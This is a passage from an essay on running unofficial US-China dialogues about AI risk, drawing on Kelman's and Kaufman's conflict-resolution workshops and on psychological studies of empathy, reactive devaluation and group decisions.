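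Saunders treats the third party's role as a set of functions that several people can share. At the Dartmouth Conference, institutions on both sides convened the meetings, others sometimes helped pay for them, and the co-chairs performed the remaining functions with the participants' help. On this view, co-chairs can do most of a third party's work. They can also do some of it better, because they know the subject and their own governments. For example, the American team in the military AI talks met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to see them again afterwards. Co-chairing also removes the need to find a facilitator whom both Beijing and Washington would accept.

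Co-chairs are worst at making observations on process. After the 75% remark, an American chair who compared what was happening in the room to a real crisis would seem to be rebuking the Chinese delegation. A Chinese chair who did so would be criticising a colleague, possibly a more senior one, in front of the Americans. Both would have good reason to say nothing. With co-chairs, participants also have no outsider to whom they can confide worries they would never mention to the other side's chair.

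Co-chairs also have less control over who comes. Kelman looked for people near the political centre of their societies who were interested in a negotiated solution. When each institution picks its own delegation, neither can stop the other from sending people who will only recite the official line.

Co-chairs may also find it harder to notice when a group has become too friendly, especially if they have run the dialogue together for years and their institutions both want it to continue. Kelman wanted the participants to form no more than an "uneasy coalition", because people who grow too close to the other side lose credibility at home. He based trust on each side's belief that the other wanted peace for its own reasons, rather than on friendship.

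Co-chairs could make up for some of this with fairly little effort. Before the meeting, they could agree that each will intervene only with their own side. After the remark, the Chinese chair would ask his colleague what he meant by 75%, and the American chair would ask hers to wait for the answer. They could also invite someone from a third country to chair one difficult session, or to comment on the process at the end of each day. The experts from other countries in the military AI talks might have been well placed to do this. These arrangements are untested, but Fisher's review gives no strong reason to think that a full outside panel would do better.

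### How much does the facilitator need to know about AI?

There is little direct evidence on what facilitators of AI talks need to know, so the best guide is what the older workshops required. Demirdöğen describes Kelman's panels as social scientists who knew about international conflict, group process and the Middle East. They needed the regional knowledge to recognise what a place name or a date meant to each side. In talks on AI, technical knowledge partly serves the same purpose. A facilitator who knew nothing about how engineers test weapons might treat the remark purely as an insult, without asking what the 75% referred to.

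Technical knowledge also helps the facilitator keep people off subjects that both sides have agreed not to discuss, because someone who can't follow the conversation won't know when to interrupt.

Too much expertise causes other problems. The social scientists at Burton's first workshop were tempted to perform for one another, and a prominent AI researcher acting as facilitator might be too. He would also find it hard not to correct a participant's figures, although the facilitator is not supposed to judge what people say. If he had already taken a public position on AI risk, participants who disagreed with it would have less reason to trust him.

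A small panel can handle this better than one person. One member could know about group process, another about relations between the United States and China, and a third about AI and how engineers test it. The technical member would ask questions and leave the answers to the participants. If the group needed to settle a factual question, it could choose its own experts. The other two members would still have to learn the vocabulary, and they could do so in the separate briefings before the meeting. In four or five hours with each delegation, they could ask what it means by a safety level and find out whether the two answers differ before anyone cites a numbered level in the joint meeting.

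## How do facilitators bring out the fears beneath stated positions?

Kelman's facilitators asked about fears directly, in the opening session of the workshop's first full day. By then the two sides had met, heard the ground rules again and named the issues that mattered most to them. Participants were not supposed to propose solutions until each side had explained its needs and fears.

The fullest record of these sessions comes from weekend workshops that Kelman ran at Harvard as part of a course, usually with four Israelis and four Palestinians. *Disarming identities* (Müller-Klestil, 2009) draws on notes from eleven of them, held between 1983 and 1999. Students took turns writing down as much as they could, so the notes are close to verbatim. Müller-Klestil, who attended the 1999 workshop as a student, focuses mainly on national identity, which he finds in almost every exchange.

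### The session step by step

The facilitator asks each side what needs an agreement would have to meet, and what fears it would have to ease, before their community could accept it. Asking about the community makes the question easier to answer, because people can describe a fear without admitting that they feel it. In 1993, for example, an Israeli said that Israelis had a deep fear of being pushed into the sea, and added that a few of them knew better.

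While one side speaks, the other may ask clarifying questions but may not argue that a need is exaggerated or a fear unfounded. People can easily get around this rule. At the 1992 workshop, a Palestinian said that his people had seen Jewish immigration as an extension of European supremacy. An Israeli then asked, as "a question for clarification", whether Palestinians granted Jews any more right to the land than colonialists had. Soon the group was arguing about whether the Israeli Labor party recognised Palestinian national rights. A real clarifying question is one that only the speaker can answer, such as what would have to happen for the fear to go away. The facilitator has to notice when a question is really an argument and step in.

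The two sides then swap roles, and afterwards each describes the other's needs and fears until the other accepts the description. Müller-Klestil calls this very difficult for participants. A Palestinian who says that Israelis fear annihilation may feel that he is giving them an excuse in front of his own colleagues.

The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed a similar rule for debates in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), and credited it to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Debaters must state an opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction before arguing against it. Rapoport also wanted them to say under what conditions the opponent would be right, and to look for ways the two of them were alike. Kelman's exercise requires less of participants, who can describe a fear accurately and still think it absurd. The results of later experiments on this kind of role reversal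 were mixed and depended on the issue and the situation.

Participants look for solutions only after this, and they leave the political obstacles until last. The 1983 workshop shows why the order might matter. The two sides agreed early that they wanted mutual recognition and peace, then got stuck on who should move first and kept returning to the political constraints on their own side. When they came to needs and fears, they found it very hard to relate to the other side and dismissed the exercise as mere "role playing".

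When the session works, participants are surprised by the other side's fears. In 1984, Palestinians had not expected Israelis, with their powerful army, to fear annihilation by the Arab world. In 1999, the Israelis were shocked that the Palestinians did not take a future state for granted. One Palestinian remarked that a nuclear power still needed reassurance from people like him.

The written lists reveal less than the discussions. Müller-Klestil counts the fear of annihilation on the Israelis' lists in 1984, 1992, 1993 and 1999, but the 1992 entry is about internal strife and the 1999 entry is about a lack of trust. An Israeli did speak of a struggle for survival in 1992, but in the discussion, so a facilitator who collected only the lists would have missed it.

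### How adversaries misread each other

Kelman and his colleagues wanted the session to correct the way adversaries interpret each other's behaviour. People tend to see their own side's hostile acts as defensive and the other side's as aggressive. In the 1999 workshop, Israelis described the escalation of the Palestinian uprising as military aggression, while Palestinians described it as restrained self-defence. One Israeli said he was ashamed when a 16-year-old Palestinian was killed, but that a soldier acting in self-defence was different.

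Psychologists measured this tendency during the Cold War. In a study published in 1965, Stuart Oskamp asked American students to rate warlike and friendly acts that both superpowers had carried out. The students approved of the same act more when he attributed it to the United States than to the Soviet Union. In a 1989 study, Gerald Sande and colleagues asked students to explain such acts, and the students gave more flattering motives for the American ones.

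A double standard can be reasonable, because the two countries were different and an American might have had good reasons to worry more about Soviet missiles than American ones. But Soviet citizens could reason the same way about American missiles. In the needs-and-fears session, each side learns what the other was afraid of when it acted, an explanation that each side usually leaves out.

The other bias, reactive devaluation, is thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger discussed it in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). In a 1986 survey, researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. When they said the plan came from President Reagan, 90% of people thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. That share was 80% when they said it came from unnamed policy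 analysts, and 44% when they said it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Ifat Maoz and colleagues found the same effect in 2002 among Israeli Jews, who rated an actual Israeli peace proposal lower if they believed Palestinians had written it.

Some of this discounting is reasonable. If Gorbachev wanted the plan, that was evidence that it was good for the Soviet Union, and a pedestrian who knew little about missiles could sensibly rely on that evidence. The effect is still a problem for negotiators, because merely making an offer can lower its value.

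In 1993 both sides thought their own concessions were huge and the other's were "mere crumbs", in Müller-Klestil's words. Reactive devaluation may explain part of this, but the two sides also disagreed about what counted as a concession. In 1999 the Israelis regarded their acceptance of a smaller Israel as the turning point of the conflict. The Palestinians objected to the phrase "giving up" because they did not think the land was Israel's to give. A list of needs helps with this kind of disagreement because each side can see beforehand what the other would value.

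Given the 80% figure for unnamed analysts, a proposal may win more support if the two delegations write it together or someone from a third country drafts it, because neither side can then dismiss it as the adversary's idea. In talks on AI, this is a reason to let a Singaporean scientist present the first draft of a testing method.

### Taking the other's view and being heard

In the restating exercise, one person has to take the other's perspective and the other is heard, which probably affect people differently. Bruneau and Saxe (2012), in *The power of being heard*, tested the two parts separately in two conflicts.

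The researchers ran their first study in Phoenix, six months after Arizona passed a strict immigration law that over 70% of its white residents supported and over 70% of Hispanic Americans opposed. They recruited 47 white Americans and 76 Mexican immigrants, and told them the purpose was to test online translation software. They randomly assigned each person to one of two roles in a short exchange by video and text. The sender wrote about the difficulties their group faced. The responder read such a statement and summed it up in their own words, without adding any opinion. Each participant's partner was a member of the other group who secretly worked for the researchers.

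Participants answered questions about the other group before and after the exchange. Bruneau and Saxe hid the nine questions they cared about among about 50 others. The nine covered, for example, how warmly participants felt towards the other group, and whether they thought its members formed their views on immigration law out of self-interest or by weighing the facts.

The second study repeated the exchange with Israelis and Palestinians, six months after Israel's invasion of Gaza. In both studies, the attitudes of White Americans and Israelis improved more after they summarised the other person's account, while those of Mexican immigrants and Palestinians improved more after they gave their own account and read the summary. Some Palestinians wrote the same kind of essay without anyone responding, and their attitudes did not change, which suggests that the benefit came from being heard.

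Bruneau and Saxe offer several explanations. People with less power already work hard to figure out what the powerful are thinking, so instructions to do so add little. They also often feel that nobody listens to them. Members of the stronger group want to see themselves as moral, and listening sympathetically lets them do so. But this may fail if they expect blame. Bruneau and Saxe cite an experiment in which white Canadians watched a documentary about a Native Canadian woman's hardships. Those who expected her people to blame them responded badly to instructions to take her perspective, and became less willing to meet a Native Canadian. This gives some support to Kelman's rule that participants leave aside who is to blame.

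When the researchers questioned people again a week later, their attitudes had returned to where they started, according to MIT News' *The power of being heard*. Bruneau said he had not expected a 15-minute exchange to have a lasting effect. The participants were members of the public talking to a stranger about ordinary hardships, so the studies can't show how a retired general would respond to a rival's account of nuclear strategy.

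A workshop may be useful even if the warmth doesn't last. Kelman wanted participants to learn what the other side could not accept, and an adviser can write that down and use it a month later, whether or not they like the other side. But the experiments do give facilitators a reason to make sure that both sides speak and listen, since a session in which everyone only spoke, or only listened, would probably help one side more than the other.

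### When one side is much stronger

Nadim Rouhana and Susan Korper raised a more basic objection in 1996, with relations between Arab and Jewish citizens of Israel in mind. The stronger side in a conflict usually wants better relations and less prejudice and can accept roughly the current arrangement, while the weaker side wants to change it. If the facilitator concentrates on mutual understanding, she helps the stronger side get what it wants, even though she thinks she is being neutral. If she turns to the distribution of power, the stronger side may think she has taken sides and leave.

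Kelman's rule of equality leaves the needs-and-fears session open to this criticism because it gives both sides' fears the same weight. One defence of the rule is that the two sides need an agreement both can accept, and a stronger party will not accept one if it feels its fears have been ignored. Kelman also kept the discussion on political needs, including statehood and an end to occupation, so that Palestinian participants did not have to settle for sympathy.

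The 1992 notes support both views. One Palestinian asked the Israelis whether they realised that Palestinians were "hostages to your fear regarding security", so the weaker side could raise the imbalance. But the Israelis' fears extended to Iraq, Libya and the rest of the region, and no Palestinian could do anything about those. Once everyone accepts such a fear as legitimate, it can become a condition that the weaker side cannot meet. A facilitator could ask, for each fear on the list, what the other side could do to reduce it. If the answer is nothing, that fear should not hold up the rest of the discussion.

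Experiments also give reason to worry about improved attitudes on the weaker side. Tamar Saguy and colleagues reported in 2009 that friendly contact in the laboratory led members of a disadvantaged group to expect fair treatment from the advantaged group, but the advantaged group then treated them no more fairly. Bruneau seems aware of the problem, since he told MIT News that researchers still have to work out which attitude changes are desirable. The researchers also noted that the dominant group often does most of the talking in dialogue programmes. They recommended equal speaking time and thought it might help if the weaker side spoke first.

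Who should speak first is less obvious in US-Chinese talks on AI, because neither country rules the other and both have nuclear weapons and strong AI industries. Which side is at a disadvantage depends on the subject. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Beijing restricted exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need. Co-chairs could let the restricted side speak first on each subject, so that neither country is treated as the weaker one.

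### What the two countries' experts fear about AI

Chinese experts worry that Americans use the language of safety to hold China back. In a collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian complains that Washington increasingly justifies export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances by citing national security. She warns that treating all AI governance as "technological containment" leaves little room to cooperate on shared risks. AI Safety in China quotes Cai Cuihong's warning that AI security must not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of skilled people.

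The demand to lift export controls may come from a fear about the talks themselves. If Chinese experts agree with Americans that a certain kind of model is dangerous, Washington could cite their agreement to justify the next restriction.

Before the official Geneva meeting of May 2024, the stated American position was that US policies to protect technology were not up for negotiation. One fear behind this position is that the Chinese will use talks to collect information, as the former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumes they do. Another is that any delay helps China catch up. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave this reason for opposing a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. He was not talking about dialogues, but the same reasoning would make an American suspicious of a Chinese proposal to slow down while experts confer. In their account for IST of a trip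 to China, three Americans insisted that common cause with China on AI risks "is not a concession", presumably because they expected readers at home to think it was.

All these people were writing or speaking for the public, so a facilitator would have to find out what lies behind their words. Suppose an American restated the Chinese fear like this: "You think that if we agree on which models are dangerous, we will use the list to decide what to ban." A Chinese participant might add that, by agreeing to the list, China would also have confirmed in writing that the ban was reasonable. If the Chinese side restated the American fear of losing secrets, an American might reply that he worried more about being called naive in Congress. Both replies are invented, but they show the kind of detail the exercise can add. The first suggests that it matters how the experts record what they agree on, and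 the second that the Americans need something they can defend at home.

The two fears also make each other worse. If Americans withhold details of their safety tests because they fear a leak, Chinese experts have more reason to suspect that safety is a pretext. If those experts then avoid the subject, Americans have more reason to think they came to collect information. Cai describes a similar trap in the wider competition, where both countries may become less secure as each seeks security through a technological lead.

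Both sides fear that one government will mistake an accident for an attack, and the Cold War experiments suggest that they are right to worry. If people attribute an adversary's acts to bad motives, they will see a failure in the rival's AI system as deliberate, even though they would see the same failure in their own system as an accident.

One exchange in the 1992 workshop suggests a way to discuss this. An Israeli explained that his country judged its neighbours by their capability, willingness and intention to attack. Egypt had the capability, but Israel felt safe enough because it saw neither willingness nor intention. A runaway AI system in another country's network would show plenty of capability, but nobody could see whether a government had intended it. The facilitator could therefore ask each side what evidence would persuade its own government that no one had. Both delegations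 would find this question comfortable, so she would have to keep them from spending the whole session on it and avoiding export controls.

### Fears that people keep to themselves

Some fears stay hidden even in a confidential meeting. In 1999, Israelis and Palestinians each seemed to accept the other's right to exist when they met the third party separately, but this acceptance disappeared during parts of the joint sessions. Müller-Klestil also noticed that participants often weakened concessions made by members of their own side. He thinks Palestinians were reluctant to say Israel had a right to exist partly because withholding recognition was one of their few sources of leverage. Admitting that a fear has gone may therefore weaken a side's bargaining position as much as admitting to the fear.

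Experts on AI have further reasons to keep quiet, some of them legal. China's revised state secrets law of 2024 also covers "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. Former American officials remain bound for life by the secrecy agreements they signed, so a former official who fears a particular Chinese programme because of an intelligence report cannot say why. Company employees have signed secrecy agreements too.

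Participants may also fear what their own side would do. A Chinese scientist might worry that local officials would hide an AI accident from Beijing, and an American might worry that the White House would ignore its own experts in a crisis. Both fears matter to whether an incident channel would work. But participants may hesitate to voice them, because the rule against quoting people outside the room doesn't protect them from the colleagues sitting next to them, and they may fear losing standing in front of the other delegation.

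An outside facilitator can hear these fears in the separate briefings, especially if she also offers to meet people one at a time. She can then ask everyone a general question, such as how news of an accident would reach each country's leaders, without revealing who prompted it.

A facilitator should not try to draw out every fear. An American who said he was afraid of how easily someone could disable the safeguards on a particular model would be telling a rival which model is vulnerable. He could instead say that he worries about safeguards in general, and the group could discuss that.

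## How do participants get past official talking points?

A participant who doesn't want to voice a fear can fall back on his government's public position. Organisers try to avoid this by inviting people who, as the former Canadian official Peter Jones explains in Duke University's *Viewing Conflicts as Problems to Be Solved Can Help Diplomacy*, can meet without the constraints of an official position, but many of them still recite the official line.

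### Why unofficial people give official answers

Some participants have to account for what they said. Americans with a security clearance must report many of their contacts with foreigners. Professors at Chinese state universities usually have to get permission to travel for work and write a report when they return, and the report is much easier to write if they said nothing new.

Participants may also keep to the official line to protect their access. An adviser is useful to a workshop because ministers will see him, and they may stop if they hear that he criticised them abroad. An American who hopes for a post in the next administration has to consider that a senator could ask about the meeting at a confirmation hearing.

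Colleagues in the room also make people more rigid. In *Looking Tough* (Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton, 1979), students bargained on someone else's behalf, in some cases while that person watched. The students who were watched used more pressure and reached worse deals for the two sides combined. They had far less at stake than workshop participants such as a professor seated beside a former minister from his own country.

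Other participants repeat the official position because they believe it. The three Americans who described their trip to China for IST wrote that they went as researchers and not as government representatives, but in the next sentence they said they had "made the American case" on loss of control. Two of them had worked on security policy in government and did not need instructions to do so.

### Talking point or conviction?

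Edy Kaufman, who has run workshops for several conflicts, writes in *Toward Innovative Solutions* that people in debate use phrases of total certainty, such as "of course" and "no doubt", and start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking. They also repeat themselves when they have run out of arguments but feel unable to stay silent. A facilitator can watch for these habits, but they are weak evidence that someone is reciting talking points, because an angry person who means every word behaves in much the same way.

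A participant's wording is slightly better evidence that he is repeating official talking points. American officials under President Biden described their technology controls as "a small yard with a high fence", and Chinese documents call for "people-centred" AI. A participant who uses either phrase probably got it from his government, though he may still agree with it.

The most helpful technique is to ask a question that the official text doesn't answer. The facilitator could ask the American which chip he would take out of the yard. She could ask the Chinese participant whether it is people-centred for a rural hospital to use an AI system at night because it can't find a doctor. Someone who has thought about the principle will probably hesitate and then say something specific, while someone who is reciting it will tend to repeat it. If he declines to answer, she has learned little, since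 he may have a view that he can't express. She shouldn't tell him that he sounds scripted, because he would then have to defend the script.

### Dealing with the prepared statement

Organizers can keep participants from reading out positions by having them send the positions in advance. In the first rounds of the Brookings-CISS dialogue, each side circulated memos beforehand. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, says in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the most useful memos set out how each side thought AI systems could fail. If a country believes its rival doesn't understand these failures, it will expect the rival to deploy unsafe systems early, which gives it a reason to cut corners itself. Meserole thinks the memos helped answer people who wanted to rush AI into military use.

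He is not a neutral judge of his own project, but the choice of subject was clever. In 2019 neither government had much of a public position on how AI fails, so the experts had to write down what they actually thought. A memo on export controls would probably have drawn out official positions instead, since people tend to be more careful on paper and superiors can check a text before it is sent.

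Kaufman does almost the reverse and lets participants deliver their talking points. Each side gets twenty minutes to prepare its case, and then the two debate for at least half an hour. The facilitators forbid anyone to propose solutions during the debate. In a second round, each side argues the other's case. Participants usually present the most extreme version of that case, either because they know no other or because it suits them to make the other side look unreasonable.

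Kaufman admits that the debate can become "a dialogue of the deaf", but he considers it necessary because it shows that neither side will talk the other into conceding, and because people often listen better once they have stated their own convictions. Kelman's ground rules, by contrast, discourage debate from the start. Memos seem better for AI experts, who have fewer grievances to air and only two or three days together.

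### Asking about cases instead of principles

Official lines consist mostly of principles, so a case that no official has considered forces people to think for themselves. Kaufman's team used this approach in a workshop on the Caucasus, with participants from Georgia, Azerbaijan and three regions that had broken away from them. The participants met in Åland, a self-governing group of Finnish islands, and studied how autonomy worked there, in Catalonia and in Puerto Rico. The organisers split each arrangement into parts, such as language, religion and the courts, then asked people as individuals to choose five features they liked and five they could put up with.

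None of the participants had come with an official position on Puerto Rico. They agreed on more than Kaufman expected and jointly issued a set of principles for their own region. But Georgia and Azerbaijan conceded more than the breakaway regions did, and the principles did not prevent later wars over South Ossetia and Nagorno-Karabakh.

Participants are more likely to get past talking points when their governments have no established position on the case under discussion. American and Chinese experts could discuss the night in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A facilitator could ask what an officer in his position would need to see if the warning came from an AI system. The 2001 collision of an American surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter would work less well, because both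 governments have a long-established account of who was to blame. Invented cases can also work. The Brookings-CISS teams used simple hypothetical scenarios to get away from their talking points.

### Asking about the debate at home

Participants can answer as experts instead of advocates when they are asked about disagreements inside their own countries. An American, for example, can explain why chip companies lobby against export controls without saying whether he agrees with the companies. The other side also learns which policies might change. This is part of what Rouhana means by seeing the adversary's society in a more differentiated way, which he thinks is especially valuable to the side with fewer resources for studying the other.

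Ryan Hass came close to asking such a question at a public Brookings event in January 2025. He asked why the Chinese participants were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass human thinking. Dong Ting of CISS replied that Chinese thought treats intelligence as endless learning from experience, whereas Western philosophy leaves more room for absolute knowledge. She added that many Chinese companies focus on practical applications.

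Her answer explains a national difference, so it leaves out Chinese people who disagree. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said publicly that his company aims for AGI. In a private session, a facilitator could ask who in Beijing finds him convincing and who doesn't. But participants may be reluctant to reveal their side's divisions to a rival who could exploit them, so the facilitator should ask both delegations and start with disagreements that have already been published.

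### Asking what would change someone's mind

Talking points rarely include the conditions that would change the speaker's mind. If an American participant says that Chinese companies can't be trusted with advanced chips, the facilitator can ask what he would need to see before he trusted one of them. He might describe an inspection he would accept, which would give the group something to work on. If he answers "nothing," the group at least learns that more evidence about chips won't help.

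The best test of this approach involved people who did not represent governments. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Over several weeks, they looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates most. Neither group moved much towards the other, and learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

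If people who can speak freely change their views so little, facilitators shouldn't expect the question to change the minds of officials' advisers. The answers may still show what the disagreement is about. The question can sound like a demand for a concession, so it is safer to ask about a factual claim than about a policy.

### Years together, and time off the agenda

Both teams in the Brookings-CISS dialogue have kept mostly the same members over the years. A participant who has already heard a colleague's speech about containment can ask about the next step, and will notice if the wording has changed since the last round. Meserole says that relationships formed in person also helped when the pandemic moved the meetings online. Xiao Qian, on the Chinese side, admits that new American sanctions still made the talks harder.

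People who found the talks pointless could leave, so those who stayed may have been more open from the start. Participants also need continued permission to return, so someone who has attended for seven years has more to lose from a rash remark than a newcomer.

Unscheduled time gets people away from their colleagues. The three Americans writing for IST say that some of their most substantive conversations in China took place in hallways, over meals and in side meetings. Meserole also values dinners and side conversations, and adds that publishing nothing for the dialogue's first few years eased some of the pressure. Organisers can arrange long breaks, mixed seating at dinner and interpreters who don't work for either delegation.

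All this evidence comes from people who enjoyed the conversations. A seemingly candid remark over dinner may also be an official message, and the rest of the group doesn't hear it. A good facilitator would therefore ask the speaker to consider repeating some of it to everyone the next morning.

### The re-entry dilemma

These techniques can change participants so much that they have trouble passing the change on to people at home, a conflict Kelman and Cohen noted. People who weren't in the room can't tell whether good arguments persuaded a participant or he gave in to flattery.

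In the summer of 1987, the Palestinian philosopher Sari Nusseibeh held secret talks with Moshe Amirav, a member of Israel's right-wing Likud party. When the talks became known, masked men beat Nusseibeh at his university, and Likud forced Amirav out. Both men had been valuable because of the people they could reach at home, and they lost much of their standing with those people by taking part in the talks.

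Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* examines unofficial security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. It asks separately whether the dialogues taught participants to think about security more cooperatively, and whether societies or governments took up the dialogues' ideas. If Kelman and Cohen are right, changing how participants think can make it less likely that their societies or governments will take up those ideas.

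Organisers mostly try to get past talking points by choosing suitable participants. The Ottawa Dialogue, which Jones directs, has about 70 participants, many of them former office-holders whose successors still listen to them, according to the University of Ottawa's *Dialogue Amidst Conflict*. But Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, studied 79 unofficial Israeli-Palestinian projects and found that choosing suitable people is rarely enough. Most organisers had only vague ideas about how their participants would influence anyone. Nearly half also worried about inviting the "usual suspects", people who already favoured peace. Such people change less in a workshop, and hardliners at home have stopped listening to them.

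Another remedy is to take ideas directly to officials. Participants who do this quietly don't have to defend themselves in public. Çuhadar's earlier research found that ideas reached the negotiations when organisers or participants visited the negotiators or joined their teams as advisers, provided the officials were open to outside advice. An Israeli organisation that ran a dialogue on Jerusalem took its ideas to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and the mediators tried some of them in the talks. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) describes people as well as ideas moving from unofficial talks into official diplomacy.

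The public may reject a result reached in secret. Some critics blame Oslo's failure partly on its secrecy, and after 2000 several organisers turned to public campaigns. Nusseibeh founded one with Ami Ayalon, a former head of Israel's internal security service, to win support for a two-state solution.

Participants can also prepare for re-entry before they leave, and Kaufman reserves the last phase of his workshops for this. The two sides could, for instance, agree on what each will say at home and check that neither account embarrasses the other side. In the Brookings-CISS dialogue, the Chinese team draws on nearly 30 experts, who meet among themselves between rounds. A participant who comes back with an unwelcome idea therefore has colleagues who know the background and can help explain it.

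The simplest remedy may be to ask participants to change less, as Kelman did when he aimed for an "uneasy coalition" rather than friendship. Hardliners in Washington would probably believe an adviser who still disliked Beijing more readily than one who came back friendly.

### What if participants can't speak for themselves?

Critics can object that the method assumes participants are free to depart from official positions, when many are not. Most Chinese experts work for state institutions, and a former vice foreign minister chaired CISS when its dialogue with Brookings began. Some Americans are former officials who hope to return to government. If such people say only what their governments would approve, dinners away from colleagues and questions about cases will produce the same positions as the official talks, stated more politely.

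This is a serious objection, but the early workshops didn't require full independence either. Political leaders chose Burton's participants, and Kelman's Palestinians came with the PLO's approval. The nearest precedent is Pugwash. The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann brought a paper to its 1964 conference in India arguing that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues, who travelled only with official permission, were unconvinced, and in 1967 the Soviet premier still defended such systems as a way to save lives. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting them.

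*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the meetings probably changed some participants' minds and that Soviet scientists then influenced policymakers, though it acknowledges that nobody can be certain. By 1969 the United States was planning its own missile defences, which gave Moscow another reason to want limits. Still, the case suggests that people who can't contradict their government in a meeting may be able to advise it afterwards.

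A second reply is that a line repeated in private can still be informative, depending on what else the speaker could have said. Suppose a Chinese participant would repeat the line nine times out of ten if Beijing were firm, and five times out of ten if it were flexible. An American who initially thought firmness and flexibility equally likely should put the chance that Beijing is firm at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, after hearing the line. If the participant departs from the line, the chance that Beijing is flexible rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. But if he would recite it whatever Beijing thought, the American would learn nothing from hearing it.

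A careful speaker's small departures from official talking points are therefore more informative than long speeches. In a conversation Brookings published in 2026, David Edelman judges public statements in a similar way. Americans often say that technology moves faster than government, but he considers it significant that people in Beijing now say so too. A departure in a workshop could also be a deliberate message from Beijing. That is useful to know, but the meeting is then working as a back channel rather than as joint analysis.

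The Americans have the opposite problem, since they may speak freely without representing anyone in power. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, had been a senior Pentagon official under President Biden. The next round of the dialogue was planned for February 2025, less than a month after President Trump took office. The Chinese could have heard Kahl's frankest opinions and still learned little about what the new government would do. They might have gained more by asking him to explain how its officials thought.

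## In what order should plenaries, one-side meetings and mixed small groups come?

How freely people speak also depends on who else is in the room. Organisers can hold a plenary for everyone, let each side meet alone in a caucus, or form breakout groups that mix the two sides. Herbert Kelman and Jay Rothman, an American conflict scholar, each worked out a fixed order for a meeting.

### Kelman's agenda

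Kelman began with a caucus for each side, where his team briefed participants, who could raise their worries before facing the other side. The joint days then followed five steps, and Kelman (2007) insists in *Interaktive Problemlösung* that organisers keep them in order.

The two sides start by exchanging information. Each describes the mood at home, the range of opinion about the conflict and where its own members stand within that range. This mostly puts people at ease, but it also gets them used to treating each other as sources of information. The next session covers needs and fears. Participants look for solutions only after that session, and the solutions have to meet both sides' needs, whereas in a negotiation each side looks after its own. They then discuss the political and psychological constraints that would stop their societies from accepting these solutions. Finally, they ask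 what they, their organisations or their governments could do about the constraints. The answer is often some form of reassurance, such as a public acknowledgement or a symbolic gesture.

Kelman delays discussion of solutions so that people don't propose answers to a problem they haven't understood. He leaves constraints until later because people who start with what their parliament would reject stop having ideas. His rule has some experimental support. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt reported in 2010 that people who learned early what the rest of their group preferred paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions.

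In his article for the journal issue edited by Wessells and colleagues, Kelman says that participants get to the last step of the agenda if time permits. A workshop that runs late therefore loses the step that matters most for transfer.

### Rothman's ARIA

Rothman calls his sequence ARIA, after its four stages: adversarial, reflexive, integrative and action. Kaufman uses it in workshops that last more than a week. Participants first do exercises in trust and listening, and reach the adversarial stage only on the seventh day. In that stage the two sides debate, and each also argues the other's case.

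On the eighth day participants explain why they hold their positions. In one version they work in threes. One person talks about the conflict, another repeats what she heard without judging it, and the third takes notes on the needs behind the words. Then they change roles. Kaufman allows at least an hour for this and another for the note-takers to report to the plenary, where needs that several groups have heard become priorities for the next stage. He warns against assuming that a whole country shares one set of needs. When Ecuadorians and Peruvians discussed their border, they found that the government was more hostile than civil society and the military more hostile still, so they spoke for each of the three separately.

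In the integrative stage, everyone sits in one mixed semicircle and invents options without having to accept them. Kaufman explains the idea with a story about an egg that rolls downhill and gets stuck in the fence between two farms. The families break it while arguing about who owns it. If they had asked why each wanted it, they might have learned that one needed the yolk for mayonnaise and the other the white for meringue. In the action stage, participants plan how to promote their ideas.

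Both men have people discuss needs before solutions, but they disagree about whether adversaries should argue first. An opening debate takes up a day, which American and Chinese AI experts can hardly spare, so Kelman's order, which omits it, suits them better. He also sets aside a session to discuss constraints, which AI experts need because the politics of export controls could block many sensible ideas. But both men argue from experience, and neither tested his order against another.

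### How long each person can speak

Kelman's standard agenda has no breakout groups. He had little need for them because he invited at most six people from each side. In larger meetings, each person has less time to speak in plenary.

If 24 people share a 90-minute plenary equally, each gets 3.75 minutes to speak, or just under two if an interpreter repeats everything in the other language after the speaker. If they split into four groups of six for the same 90 minutes, each gets 15 minutes, or about 7.5 with interpretation.

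The disadvantage is that each participant hears less of the discussion. The four groups talk for a total of 360 minutes, but nobody hears more than 90. If each group then reports to the plenary for five minutes, it has to summarize 18 minutes of conversation in each minute.

A plenary is the best place for things that everyone has to hear. If the rules are explained there, nobody can later claim not to have known them, and if a senior participant softens his position, both delegations hear it. The group can also agree on a record there. But someone with two minutes to speak in front of eleven compatriots will probably make a safe statement.

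### Information that stays hidden

Even with enough time, a group may not bring out what its members know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on paper. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose the best one. In other groups, each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. The four members still had all the information between them, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose that candidate.

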